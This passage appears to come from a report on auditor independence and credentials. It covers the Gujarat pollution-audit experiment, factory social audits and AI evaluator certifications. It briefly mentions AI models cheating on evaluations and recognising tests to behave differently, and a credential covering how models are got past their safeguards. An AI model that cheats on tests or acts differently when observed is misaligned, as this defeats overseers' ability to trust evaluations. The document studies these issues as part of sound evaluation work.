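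One audit now often serves several buyers. *Latest Better Buying data shows reducing duplicative audits now a cornerstone* reports that over 85% of suppliers surveyed had buyers who requested an audit or other verification, and that 92.5% of those asked said their buyers accepted existing audits. Reusing an audit can save a supplier thousands of dollars a year. But if five retailers rely on one lenient audit, it misleads all five, and none has a second report to compare it with.

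### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditors were well qualified on paper. Each team of four needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified teams every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. Auditors who filed a false report could lose their certification.

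The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although visiting a typical textile plant three times and analysing the samples properly would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

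The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
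3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare both groups of auditors' readings with independent measurements.

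The clearest sign of false reporting was in the figures for particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% were above it. In the backchecks, 19% fell in that range and 59% were above the limit.

The backchecks did not cluster just below the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the government had set a limit that most plants could just meet. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. This fits with invented readings, because an auditor who makes up a figure needs it only to comply and has no particular reason to put it far below the limit.

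The pattern held across the eight air and water pollutants in the study. The table combines the researchers' main estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit when backchecked | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

If we assume that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, they passed about 65% of the readings that were over the limit under the old system and about 14% under the new one. These figures are equivalent to an examination's false-pass rate. A regulator who saw a compliant reading could be about 66% confident in it under the old system and 92% under the new one. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

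Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. Better firms joining the scheme cannot explain this result, though a firm could perhaps have sent its better teams to the plants under the new system. Each firm had the same certification under both systems, so the certification had not been enough to make the firms report honestly.

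### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit, the researchers themselves measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

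The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator's penalties explain this fairly well. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases when it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. As in the Ketek trial, the benefit of an accurate report depended on how its recipients responded.

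Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment had too few plants to test each change separately, so it tested them all together and cannot show what random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the backchecks would have achieved alone.

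There is some weaker evidence about two of the parts. When the accuracy bonus began, at the start of the second year, reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but something else might have changed that January. The final round of backchecks was the first to include plants under the old system. Audit firms whose clients had recently been checked in that round reported more accurately at old-system plants, but not at new-system plants, probably because they had learned that old-system plants might be checked too.

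The researchers doubted that most of the parts would work well alone, and their reasons are persuasive. An auditor who received a higher fee without checks could keep the money. With backchecks alone, plants would still hire auditors known for leniency. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part of the reform would have no good evidence that this part worked alone.

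The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independently chosen auditors do better, and called the old system a straw man. But the old system was the law in Gujarat, and although the direction of the result was predictable, the size of the effect was not obvious. The same blogger credited the study with creating the momentum to overcome resistance inside the regulator.

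Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its audit rules in 2012 and issued a revised scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development projects and supported this one. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines require auditors to be assigned at random and their work to be checked.

In August 2025 India introduced national rules for environmental auditors. Individuals can qualify through an examination or a review of their experience, and must then register. The rules provide for random assignment of auditors, but registered auditors may also take work from the company behind a project, including checking the company's own compliance report, according to a summary on the blog dramarnathgiri (2025). An auditor might then go easy on a company in a randomly assigned audit in the hope of getting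 paid work from it later. The rules left the fees, the examination syllabus and the method of random assignment to later guidelines, according to Corporate Affairs Bulletin's *Environment Audit Rules, 2025*.

Some people now propose central assignment for AI auditors as well. The backcheck would be the hardest part to copy. Two teams can measure the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar results, but to get comparable results from an AI model they would need to use the same version, the same settings and the same rule for scoring an attempt in which the model cheated. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on that rule, so a bonus for matching another tester's figure might reward evaluators for making the same choices, even if those choices were wrong.

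### Which auditors record more violations

Researchers have not run an experiment like Gujarat's on factory audits, but they have studied many audit records. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses records of 16,795 social audits, which examine working conditions, at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The records came from one of the world's largest social auditing companies. The audits took place between 2004 and 2009 and found an average of 6.5 violations each.

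The researchers compared audits of the same factory by different teams, which removed the effect of lasting differences between factories, such as size and industry. They also accounted for the number of auditors, the year and how many times the company had audited the factory before.

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
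| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | About 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Each extra course in auditing skills taken by the best-trained member | 0.14 more |
| A team member had a postgraduate degree | No clear difference |

Auditors who had worked longer at the company also reported more violations, but each extra year added less than the one before. The published coefficients imply that the number peaks at roughly nine years. Experienced auditors may know more ways to find hidden problems but also feel freer to ignore trivial ones.

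The results on training are the most relevant to credentials. Audit teams recorded about one more violation when their best-trained member had taken seven more courses in practical skills, such as detecting a manipulated payroll. Training in the rules of a particular certification scheme, such as SA8000, made no clear difference, and neither did training by the retailer. An issuer that wanted to help auditors find problems would do better to test them on detecting a manipulated payroll than on the clauses of a standard.

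The differences between teams are harder to interpret. A team that records more violations may be more thorough or just fussier, and no one repeated these audits to find out. The company also did not assign teams at random, although managers told the researchers that assignments depended mainly on languages, availability and the need for a qualified leader. Short and colleagues suggest that female auditors may search more persistently or follow rules more strictly, and that female workers may talk more openly to them, but the data are not enough to separate these explanations.

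The 8% difference for payment looks small compared with the result in Gujarat, likely in part because the factories in this study had much less control over the audit. Retailers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that received the bill could not easily switch to another auditor. The audit company also depended on the retailers for future work, whoever paid. This suggests that the power to choose the auditor does more damage than the payment itself, although a comparison of two such different studies is only weak evidence.

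The researchers recommended rotating auditors, but when the work is complicated, a new auditor must spend time learning how the place operates. Rotation would have a similar drawback in AI evaluation, where internal knowledge of a system helps a tester find faults. A 4% drop in recorded violations is a reason to change some of the team between visits, but probably not all of it.

### The fire at Ali Enterprises

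On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Locked exits and barred windows trapped some of them. Three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety.

Social Accountability International (SAI), a non-profit body in New York, wrote the standard used for that certificate. Its sister organisation, Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), accredited the certification bodies. One of these, the Italian company RINA, issued the certificate on 20 August, according to SAI's *Q & A* (2012). A RINA subcontractor had carried out the audit. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reports that SAI got much of its financing from corporations.

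Besides the problem with its fire exits, the factory was not legally registered, according to *Factory certification body fails to assist victims of Karachi factory fire* (2012) by the Clean Clothes Campaign, an international network of labour groups. A worker later told the Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on days when auditors came. Other workers said managers had forced them to lie to auditors sent by foreign buyers, according to WSR Network, which campaigns for workers to have a leading role in enforcing labour standards.

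A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson. An auditor could not have predicted that, but could have checked whether the doors opened. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) describes SA8000 certification as the result of an audit of policies, procedures and documents. A team that relied too heavily on documents might approve an evacuation plan without testing the exits.

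The certificate itself may have done harm. *Pakistan* (2020), an article published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, argues that once the factory was certified as safe, neither its owners nor its main customer, the German retailer KiK, had an incentive to make it safer. Without a certificate, KiK might have had to ask whether the factory was safe.

### What the audits at Rana Plaza covered

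In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories inside under the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a scheme set up by retailers and importers. The audits covered working conditions, including wages, hours and fire safety, but did not include an engineer's survey of whether the building could carry the factories' weight. The building's owner had added floors without permission.

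The checklist used by the company that Short and colleagues studied illustrates what such an audit can miss. Its health and safety section had seven items on emergencies, five on fire, eight on toilets and eight on the work floor. The emergency items included locked exits, missing lights and unmarked aisles, but none concerned the building's structure. An auditor could have completed every item correctly at Rana Plaza without learning that the building was about to collapse.

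After the collapse, many of the retailers signed the Accord, a legally binding agreement to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on fire safety and structural repairs in Bangladesh. Engineers inspected the buildings, the signatories jointly paid for the inspections, and trade unions shared control. The Accord therefore changed inspectors' qualifications, what they looked at and who they answered to.

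### Telling the causes apart

These failures call for different remedies. At Rana Plaza the main problem was narrow scope, and the solution was to send an engineer. SoftServe's test at the hospital in Singapore was also too narrow. It did not cover whether a busy doctor would notice a wrong summary, and a better exam for testers would not have closed that gap.

In Gujarat the problem was mostly a conflict of interest. Audit firms with the same certification reported much more truthfully when the plant no longer chose and paid them and someone checked their work. More training in chemistry would have done little to improve reports from auditors who never took samples.

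The link between skills courses and recorded violations in factory audits suggests that auditors' incompetence also matters. An examination could help with that problem if it tests the right skills.

Ali Enterprises is harder to classify. The standard covered locked exits, so the auditors may have been careless or badly trained, the managers may have deceived them, or somebody may have wanted the factory to pass. Any of these would produce the same clean report. The direction of an auditor's mistakes can sometimes help distinguish incompetence from bias. An incompetent person measuring pollution should report too much about as often as too little, yet the auditors in Gujarat overwhelmingly reported too little. But an incompetent factory auditor mostly overlooks problems, so the mistakes favor the factory, just as a bribed auditor's would. It is equally hard to tell why an AI evaluator missed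 a fault. A client could learn more from a backcheck or a planted fault.

### APSCA: a credential for social auditors

Auditing companies responded to doubts about their work by creating a credential for individual auditors. UL, an American safety testing company that sells social compliance audits, helped to found the Association of Professional Social Compliance Auditors (APSCA) in 2015. The association concentrated at first on members from the auditing industry. Cause IQ, a database of non-profit organisations, lists more than 55 member firms and over 4,000 member auditors, and describes APSCA's work as membership and certification programmes. APSCA therefore seems to depend heavily on the profession it oversees.

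APSCA piloted its examination in Turkey in November 2017. The pilot involved two days of multiple-choice questions, short answers, case studies and simulated interviews, according to *Association of Professional Social Compliance Auditors (APSCA)* by International Associates, a firm that took part. The examination now has three parts. According to an unofficial software specification by Foomstack, candidates take the first two online under supervision and the third with an interviewer. Candidates need at least 20 days of auditing experience before the third part, according to Foomstack's *REQ-004*.

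The simulated interview is a sensible choice, because an auditor must recognise rehearsed answers and get frightened workers to talk. But 20 days is short compared with the 3,000 hours a trial monitor normally needs.

Auditors who pass the APSCA examination become Certified Social Compliance Auditors. Associate auditors, who have not yet passed, need their firm's approval to enrol. In the early years APSCA also had a registered level, whose members had the same rights as certified auditors, according to its *Code and Standards of Professional Conduct* (2023). This kept audits going while the examination was new, but buyers could not treat full membership rights as proof that an auditor had passed.

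The code binds firms as well as individuals, so in principle it can apply to an employer that gives its auditors too little time. Where the rules do not cover a situation, APSCA expects members to use professional judgement and follow the principles behind the code.

An ethics team handles complaints. In a podcast, APSCA discussed a "substantiation gap", presumably the difference between the misconduct people report and the misconduct it can prove. A bribe usually leaves no record, the audit report will look normal, and a worker who saw the bribe may lose her job if she speaks. Investigators would find it much easier to show that an auditor had missed something if another auditor had visited the same factory the following week.

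APCER's *APSCA 2025* (2026) summarises the association's latest annual report. Member firms carried out more than 191,000 audits in 162 countries in 2025, and a certified auditor led or supervised 97.5% of them. This is wide coverage for a voluntary credential only a few years old, but the figure combines auditors who were at the factory with those who supervised, and it does not measure how many violations the teams missed.

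APSCA's governance resembles CREST's. APSCA's chairman, Avedis Seferian, is also the chief executive of Worldwide Responsible Accredited Production (WRAP), which certifies factories. He knows the business well, but buyers have to trust an industry body to discipline its own members. Members also use the credential to sell their services. TÜV Rheinland's *FAQs on our auditors and our services*, for example, cites APSCA registration to explain how the company ensures its auditors' expertise.

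### The critics and APSCA's case

Labour groups mostly object to social auditing itself, whoever does it. In *Solidarity statement on the anniversary of the Ali Enterprises fire*, the Clean Clothes Campaign called auditing companies "utterly inadequate to detect and address actual worker rights violations". On this view, better training is not enough, because auditors would still visit for only a day or two, at the request of a company that would prefer they found nothing. Workers are in the factory every day, so critics would give them and their unions the power to report dangers and have them corrected.

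APSCA (2017), by contrast, describes independent audits as a tool for improving workplaces around the world. The association aims to make auditors more professional, consistent and credible, and promises a certification process with consistent training, background checks and demonstrated competence.

Both positions fit part of the evidence. Training seems to help auditors find more, so the examination may well be worthwhile. But under APSCA's credential, the factory or retailer can still choose the auditor, limit the scope and ignore the report, which are the problems labour groups care about most. APSCA could answer some of the criticism by measuring what its members miss. Repeating a random 1% of the 2025 audits would take about 1,900 visits, which is a lot for a small association but not for an industry that carried out 191,000.

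### Assurance of sustainability reports

Large companies also publish reports on their emissions, workforce and effects on the communities around them. Many hire an outside firm to provide assurance, an independent opinion on whether the report is reliable. With limited assurance, the firm does relatively little testing and states that it found nothing to suggest the report was materially wrong. Reasonable assurance takes more work and leads to a positive opinion that the report is right, as in an ordinary financial audit.

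Until recently, assurers followed a mixture of general and national standards. In November 2024 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued ISSA 5000, a standard for sustainability reports. It covers both levels of assurance and applies to reports on periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. In January 2025 a related board published a matching ethics standard, IESSA, which includes rules on independence, such as limits on the other services an assurer can sell to the same client. Both standards are meant for any competent assurer, including those who are not accountants.

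Accountants compete for sustainability audits with engineering, consulting and certification firms. An engineer may be much better at judging whether a cement plant has estimated its emissions properly, but an accountant usually works under stricter independence rules and faces inspections by a regulator. European Union law lets member states admit other assurers alongside financial auditors if those assurers meet equivalent requirements. More competition may bring in useful expertise, but in Strausz's model it also makes honesty harder to sustain.

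Inspections do not guarantee good work either. IFIAR's *2025 Annual Survey of Inspection Findings* (2026) reports that regulators found at least one problem in 35% of the financial audits they inspected at the six largest networks of accounting firms, compared with 34% the year before. Regulators often select riskier audits, so the rate for all audits may be lower. They found these problems even though financial auditors have had examinations, licences and detailed standards for decades. Without inspections, outsiders would know much less about how often auditors' work falls short.

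The European Union had planned to make assurance of sustainability reports compulsory for many companies and eventually to move from limited to reasonable assurance. It has since scaled back both plans through amendments known as the Omnibus. The new directive entered into force on 18 March 2026, and Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026) gives 19 March 2027 as the deadline for member states to put its reporting rules into national law.

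Only companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover now have to report under the CSRD, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026). Non-European groups must also report if they have enough turnover in the EU. Limited assurance remains compulsory, and Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026) says the European Commission must adopt a standard for it by 1 July 2027. The Commission no longer has to adopt one for reasonable assurance because lawmakers wanted to avoid extra cost and complexity, according to Mondaq's *The Omnibus saga comes to an end for now*.

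The amendments also restrict the information that reporting companies can demand from smaller suppliers. *Omnibus package*, from Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, describes a version in which suppliers with up to 1,000 employees need only provide the information specified in a voluntary reporting standard. This spares small firms a lot of paperwork but leaves the assurer with less evidence about the supply chain. The firm that the German retailer pays to check its report may never learn whether the exits at a factory in Karachi were locked.

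## Renewal: keeping a credential true as the work changes

Renewal is needed because a certificate shows what someone could do on the day of the examination, and it becomes weaker evidence of their current ability as time passes. It does not address misreporting by people who still have the skills. Gujarat's regulator recertified its audit teams every two years, but they still reported false readings, even though they knew how to take samples.

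Helen Marsh could pass an exam, move into management and forget how to run a test. She could also keep her skills but never learn new attacks as the old ones stop working. Or software could take over the task, in which case her certificate would still be accurate, but her clients would need somebody who can tell when the software is wrong.

### What each remedy proves

Issuers mostly use four remedies, and each works better against some of these problems than others.

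| Remedy | Holder has forgotten | Methods have changed | Software does the task | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study hours | Shows attendance, not recall | Helps if the course is current | May teach the new tools | The holder's time |
| Re-examination | Detects it directly | Detects it if the issuer has rewritten the questions | Detects it if the tasks match what people still do | Fees, preparation and new questions |
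| Evidence of recent work | A good sign of practice | Weak, since people can keep using old methods | Weak, since the software may have done the work | Reviewers' time and client confidentiality |
| Expiry | Proves nothing alone, but makes the holder do one of the above | Same | Same | Competent people who don't bother to renew |

Suppose 100 people passed an examination three years ago. Eighty still test systems for a living, and 95% of those are still competent. The other 20 have become managers, and only 40% of those are still competent. A renewal examination that passes 90% of the competent people and 20% of the others would leave 79 holders, 96% of them competent. Asking instead for proof of recent testing work would leave 80 holders, 95% of them competent, and would cost much less.

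The answer is different if the methods have changed. Suppose only 60% of the working testers and 20% of the managers have kept up. Requiring proof of recent work would then leave a group in which 60% are competent, while an up-to-date examination would leave one in which 83% are. An issuer therefore needs to know why its certificates are going out of date before it can choose a remedy.

AI may also make recent work a poorer sign of skill. An article from SANS, which sells security training, argues that testers who let AI do too much of the thinking lose some of the skill that makes them effective, and may "mistake fluency for competence". This is a practitioner's plausible argument, not a measurement. If it is right, a tester could work steadily for three years and still forget a lot.

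### CHECK: a title on top of the examination

Britain's CHECK scheme for testing government systems now uses all four remedies. Until recently testers qualified by passing an approved examination, but NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) instead requires a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Team leaders needed a Principal or Chartered title by 31 March 2025, and team members a Practitioner title by 31 March 2026, according to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*. Anyone who missed their deadline could no longer work in the scheme.

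To earn the professional title, applicants must show more than a technical examination tests. The Cyber Scheme's *Application Guidance for Professional Registration* requires them to submit evidence of their competence and references from at least two professionals who know their work, and then attend an interview. Those who have not passed a suitable examination in the last three years must also take one. At Principal level, applicants must show that they have done some supervision, act with integrity and plan their own development.

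These additions are sensible, given that Knowles and colleagues found that British testing failed mainly in scoping and reporting. But the two bodies that can award the title assess people differently. CREST (2024) developed a method that requires no interview for most applicants, so a client who sees the title cannot tell whether anyone questioned its holder in person.

The UK Cyber Security Council's *UK CSC update on UK CSC Professional Registration and Re-Validation Requirements* (2025) still requires title holders to keep a valid, examined technical certificate from CREST or The Cyber Scheme, on a three-year cycle. CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* states that holders must also complete 75 hours of professional development every three years, although the Council was still working out the details. Firms must give their testers suitable training plans, which may include sending team leaders to at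 least two NCSC events a year. They must also carry out CHECK tests regularly to stay in the scheme.

The study requirement may well be the most expensive part of renewal. Seventy-five hours is ten working days, so a firm that charges £700 a day for a tester gives up £7,000 of sales per person in each cycle. Good training may justify that, but hours of study are much weaker evidence of competence than an examination.

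The Council did not explain in its announcement why it chose three years. It agreed the period in consultation with a technical panel and the two bodies that sell the examinations, which earn more when testers resit more often. Three years could still be right, and the Council could test this by publishing how many experienced testers fail at renewal. The interval could be longer if almost everybody passes, but a failure rate of one third would mean that many clients have been relying on out-of-date certificates.

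### OSCP+ and the revenue objection

OffSec, which runs the 24-hour practical examination for the OSCP, faced this suspicion when it introduced a certificate that expires. Since November 2024, candidates who pass receive both an OSCP, which lasts for life, and an OSCP+, which lasts three years. According to OffSec's *Everything you need to know about the OSCP+* (2024), this is the only difference between them.

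A penetration tester who blogs at Frostguardsec objected that somebody with three years' experience would gain nothing by paying $799 to renew and should take a more advanced certificate instead. The blogger suspected OffSec of exploiting the OSCP's reputation, but accepted that the price was "not outrageous" and that letting holders keep the old certificate for life was generous.

One way to test the objection is to ask what an employer learns from each payment. Holders can renew in three ways:

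- They can take a recertification examination in the last six months before expiry. The fee covers one attempt, and anyone who fails has to buy another. The employer gets a new result from a practical test.
- They can pass another qualifying OffSec examination, such as the one for experienced testers. This is good evidence of current skill, but OffSec also requires its annual maintenance fee, which tells the employer nothing more.
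- They can earn 120 study credits over three years and pay the fee of $145 a year, or $435 in all. OffSec accepts conference talks, published research and practical training elsewhere, and also sells content that counts. The employer learns that the holder has kept studying, but not how well she can now break into a machine.

The objection is partly right. OffSec says the fee pays for administering the certificates that expire, but it is hard to see why someone who has just passed a harder examination would need three years of administration. OffSec also calls renewal "purely optional", an odd description of a safeguard against outdated skills. But a company interested only in revenue would probably have made every OSCP expire.

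The blogger also overlooks people who passed and then stopped testing. An employer can see from the date on an OSCP that the holder passed in 2021, but not whether she has done any testing since. A renewal examination would show this, and so would a reference from her last client.

### When software does the testing

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) test the security of a large American university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours' work. They also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which one model directs a group of others and a separate component checks their findings before submission.

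Each weakness earned points for how serious it was and how technically difficult it was to find and exploit. The table shows some of the results.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
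| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (an older research agent) with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional. The agents submitted more false findings than people did and struggled with programs that require clicking on a screen. The researchers designed both ARTEMIS and the scoring system, and ten people is a small sample. But all the models date from 2025 and newer ones are much more capable, so the results probably understate what agents can do now.

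A certificate that proves its holder can break into machines unaided therefore means less to a client than it did a few years ago. It may still be good evidence that she understands how attacks work, which she needs to reject false findings. When ARTEMIS ran on GPT-5, five of the 11 findings it submitted were wrong and would have wasted the time of a client who received them.

Testing firms have adopted AI quickly but keep it under supervision. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports on a CREST survey of 26 firms that imitate particular attackers, mostly for financial companies. Of these firms, 81% used AI beyond experimentation, most often for reporting. None of the 11 regulated firms that answered a question about autonomy let AI carry out tests by itself, and only one commercial firm did. But waiting for a person to approve each step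 slows the simulated attack and may give the client's defenders more time than a real attacker would.

### CREST's accreditation for firms that use AI

On 28 July 2026, CREST opened applications for an accreditation covering the use of AI in penetration testing. The accreditation applies to firms, and individual testers do not sit an examination for it. More than 50 members had already started the process.

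CREST added two sets of requirements. Kucinic, in *How Does Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?*, describes them from the point of view of an accredited firm. One covers responsible use of AI across the whole company and belongs to CREST's general requirements. It applies whenever AI handles client material such as source code, passwords or screenshots, even if the AI only summarises it. The other is an optional annex for penetration testing, under which a firm must show that it:

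1. defines where AI fits into its testing method and keeps qualified people responsible for the outcome;
2. keeps AI within the scope that the client has authorised;
3. protects client data that AI processes;
4. controls attack material that AI generates;
5. has qualified testers confirm each finding and decide how serious it is;
6. has an expert review every report before the client receives it.

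The annex excludes fully autonomous attacks. Poireault (2026) reports in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* that CREST can enforce the requirements through its existing complaints and disciplinary process, which it could not do with the voluntary charter that more than 100 organisations had signed.

The first ten firms had received the accreditation by 3 September, about five weeks after applications opened. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) lists them as Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass.

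Five weeks is fast. Kucinic, Packetlabs' vice-president of operations, writes that the new standards changed only how his firm documents its practices, not how it tests. Packetlabs may already have been careful. But Power's account of auditing gives reason to worry about a standard that firms can meet by writing things down. As Kucinic describes them, none of the six areas requires a firm to measure how many of the AI's mistakes its testers catch. CREST could measure this by planting false findings in a firm's work and counting how many reach the report.

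### Three years is a long time in AI evaluation

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Lin and colleagues list success rates of 35% for the first and 55% for the second on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with the same software around each model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by June 2026 METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator who earned a three-year certificate when GPT-5 came out would not have to renew it until August 2028.

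Firms' accreditations are also changing faster than individual testers are re-examined. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that in August 2026, a month after its first AI accreditation, CREST opened another for firms that test clients' AI systems. A penetration tester who passed an examination in spring 2026 might not face another until 2029.

Renewing every four months would be unreasonable, and much of what an evaluator knows, such as experimental design, statistics and clear reporting, does not go out of date that quickly. The limits of a 100-report sample, for example, are the same whichever model a system uses. Knowledge of current tools and attacks goes out of date faster, because a developer can block an attack pattern within weeks of learning about it.

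How long a certificate should last depends largely on how much of the examination tests durable knowledge and how much tests perishable knowledge, such as current tools and attacks. Suppose half of the remaining perishable knowledge goes out of date each year. After three years, 30% of an examination's content will still be useful if it gives 80% of its marks to perishable knowledge, compared with more than 80% if it gives 20%. An issuer could therefore examine the durable part every five years or so and require a short practical test on a recent model every year.

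Even the durable part needs occasional revision. An evaluator who learned experimental design a few years ago may never have considered that a model could recognise a test and behave differently. An examination on statistics alone would also pass people who had never got a model to misbehave.

### The person, the tools or the firm

If AI evaluators use AI in their ordinary work, it seems natural to let them use it in the exam, but the exam would then partly test the tools. In Lin and colleagues' results, GPT-5 scored 19, 39 or 53 depending on the software around it, so a weak candidate with good software could beat a stronger one with poor software. The issuer could give everyone the same tools, but it would need a new pass mark whenever it updated them, because what the judges expect a barely competent person to do depends on the tools.

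Examining people without AI avoids this problem and makes sense for the work that people still have to do themselves. An issuer could give each candidate 20 findings from an AI agent, eight of them false, and ask which ones belong in the report and why. A candidate who accepted every finding would get 12 right, so the pass mark would have to be well above 60%. These questions are much cheaper to mark than a 24-hour practical, and the issuer can replace them by running a newer agent.

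The firm's process matters because tools change between one examination and the next. *The use of Artificial Intelligence AI technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2025), from Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, advises testing and certification organisations to name someone who decides whether an AI system is fit for purpose, and to review the system's performance regularly. Fenwick Testing could try each new agent on a system with planted faults before using it for a client, which might take a few days. The hospital would then learn how many faults the agent finds, but not whether Helen would notice if it reported one that wasn't there.

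## Credentials already offered to AI evaluators

Helen Marsh could choose from several AI credentials by the end of 2026, most of them new. CompTIA launched one in February, and OffSec's first examination date was in July. The credentials cover AI governance and audit, security, and the auditing of management systems, but very few require a candidate to test an AI system.

### What a person can obtain

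Two professional associations offer examinations in governance and audit. One of them, the IAPP, has long certified privacy professionals and awards the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) credential. Its *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) lists no required prior qualification and recommends at least 30 hours of study.

ISACA, an association of IT auditors, is more selective about who may take its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) examination. According to its *How to get AAIA certified*, candidates need either ISACA's own certificate in auditing information systems or one of eight other auditing and accountancy qualifications. This rule probably raises the share of competent candidates. But few accountants have ever tested a language model, and the earlier qualifications only show competence in ordinary auditing.

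ISACA's *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA* argues that people who audit AI must know data science, statistics and mathematics, but the AAIA exam appears to have little room for these subjects. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives 33% of the content to governance and risk, 46% to AI operations and 21% to auditing tools and techniques. "Testing techniques" is one of seven topics under operations, so if the seven are weighted equally, about six of the 90 questions concern testing.

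The security credentials differ more than their names suggest. The Offensive AI Analyst (GOAA) from GIAC, a certification body affiliated with SANS, mainly covers using AI to attack other targets, for example by writing phishing emails or faking a voice. Only a small part of it covers getting a model past its own safeguards. A hospital that saw "Offensive AI" on a CV could easily assume that the applicant knew how to attack AI systems. GIAC's AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT) is much closer to AI red-teaming, but GIAC sells it only with a course until it goes on general sale on 9 February 2027.

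CompTIA's SecAI+ exam is mainly for defenders, and 40% of its content covers securing AI systems. Candidates get up to 60 questions, some of them practical, in 60 minutes, which leaves little time to investigate anything.

Learn Prompting, a training company, offers the AI Red Teaming Professional (AIRTP+) credential. The company's *AI Red Teaming* says the badge will show recruiters that its holder is "in the top 1% of AI Red Teaming experts", but gives no supporting figures. Anyone who fails gets a free second attempt, which makes a pass weaker evidence of skill.

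The last credential in the table, from the certification body TRECCERT, is for people who audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. "Not stated" means the issuer's description of the credential does not include the information.

| Credential | Entry requirements | Examination | Work on a live system? | Expiry | Issuer sells training? | Accredited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
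| IAPP AIGP | None listed | 100 multiple-choice questions, 2¾ hours | No | 2 years | Yes | No |
| ISACA AAIA | Auditing or accountancy qualification | 90 multiple-choice questions, 2½ hours | No | 3 years | Yes | Not stated |
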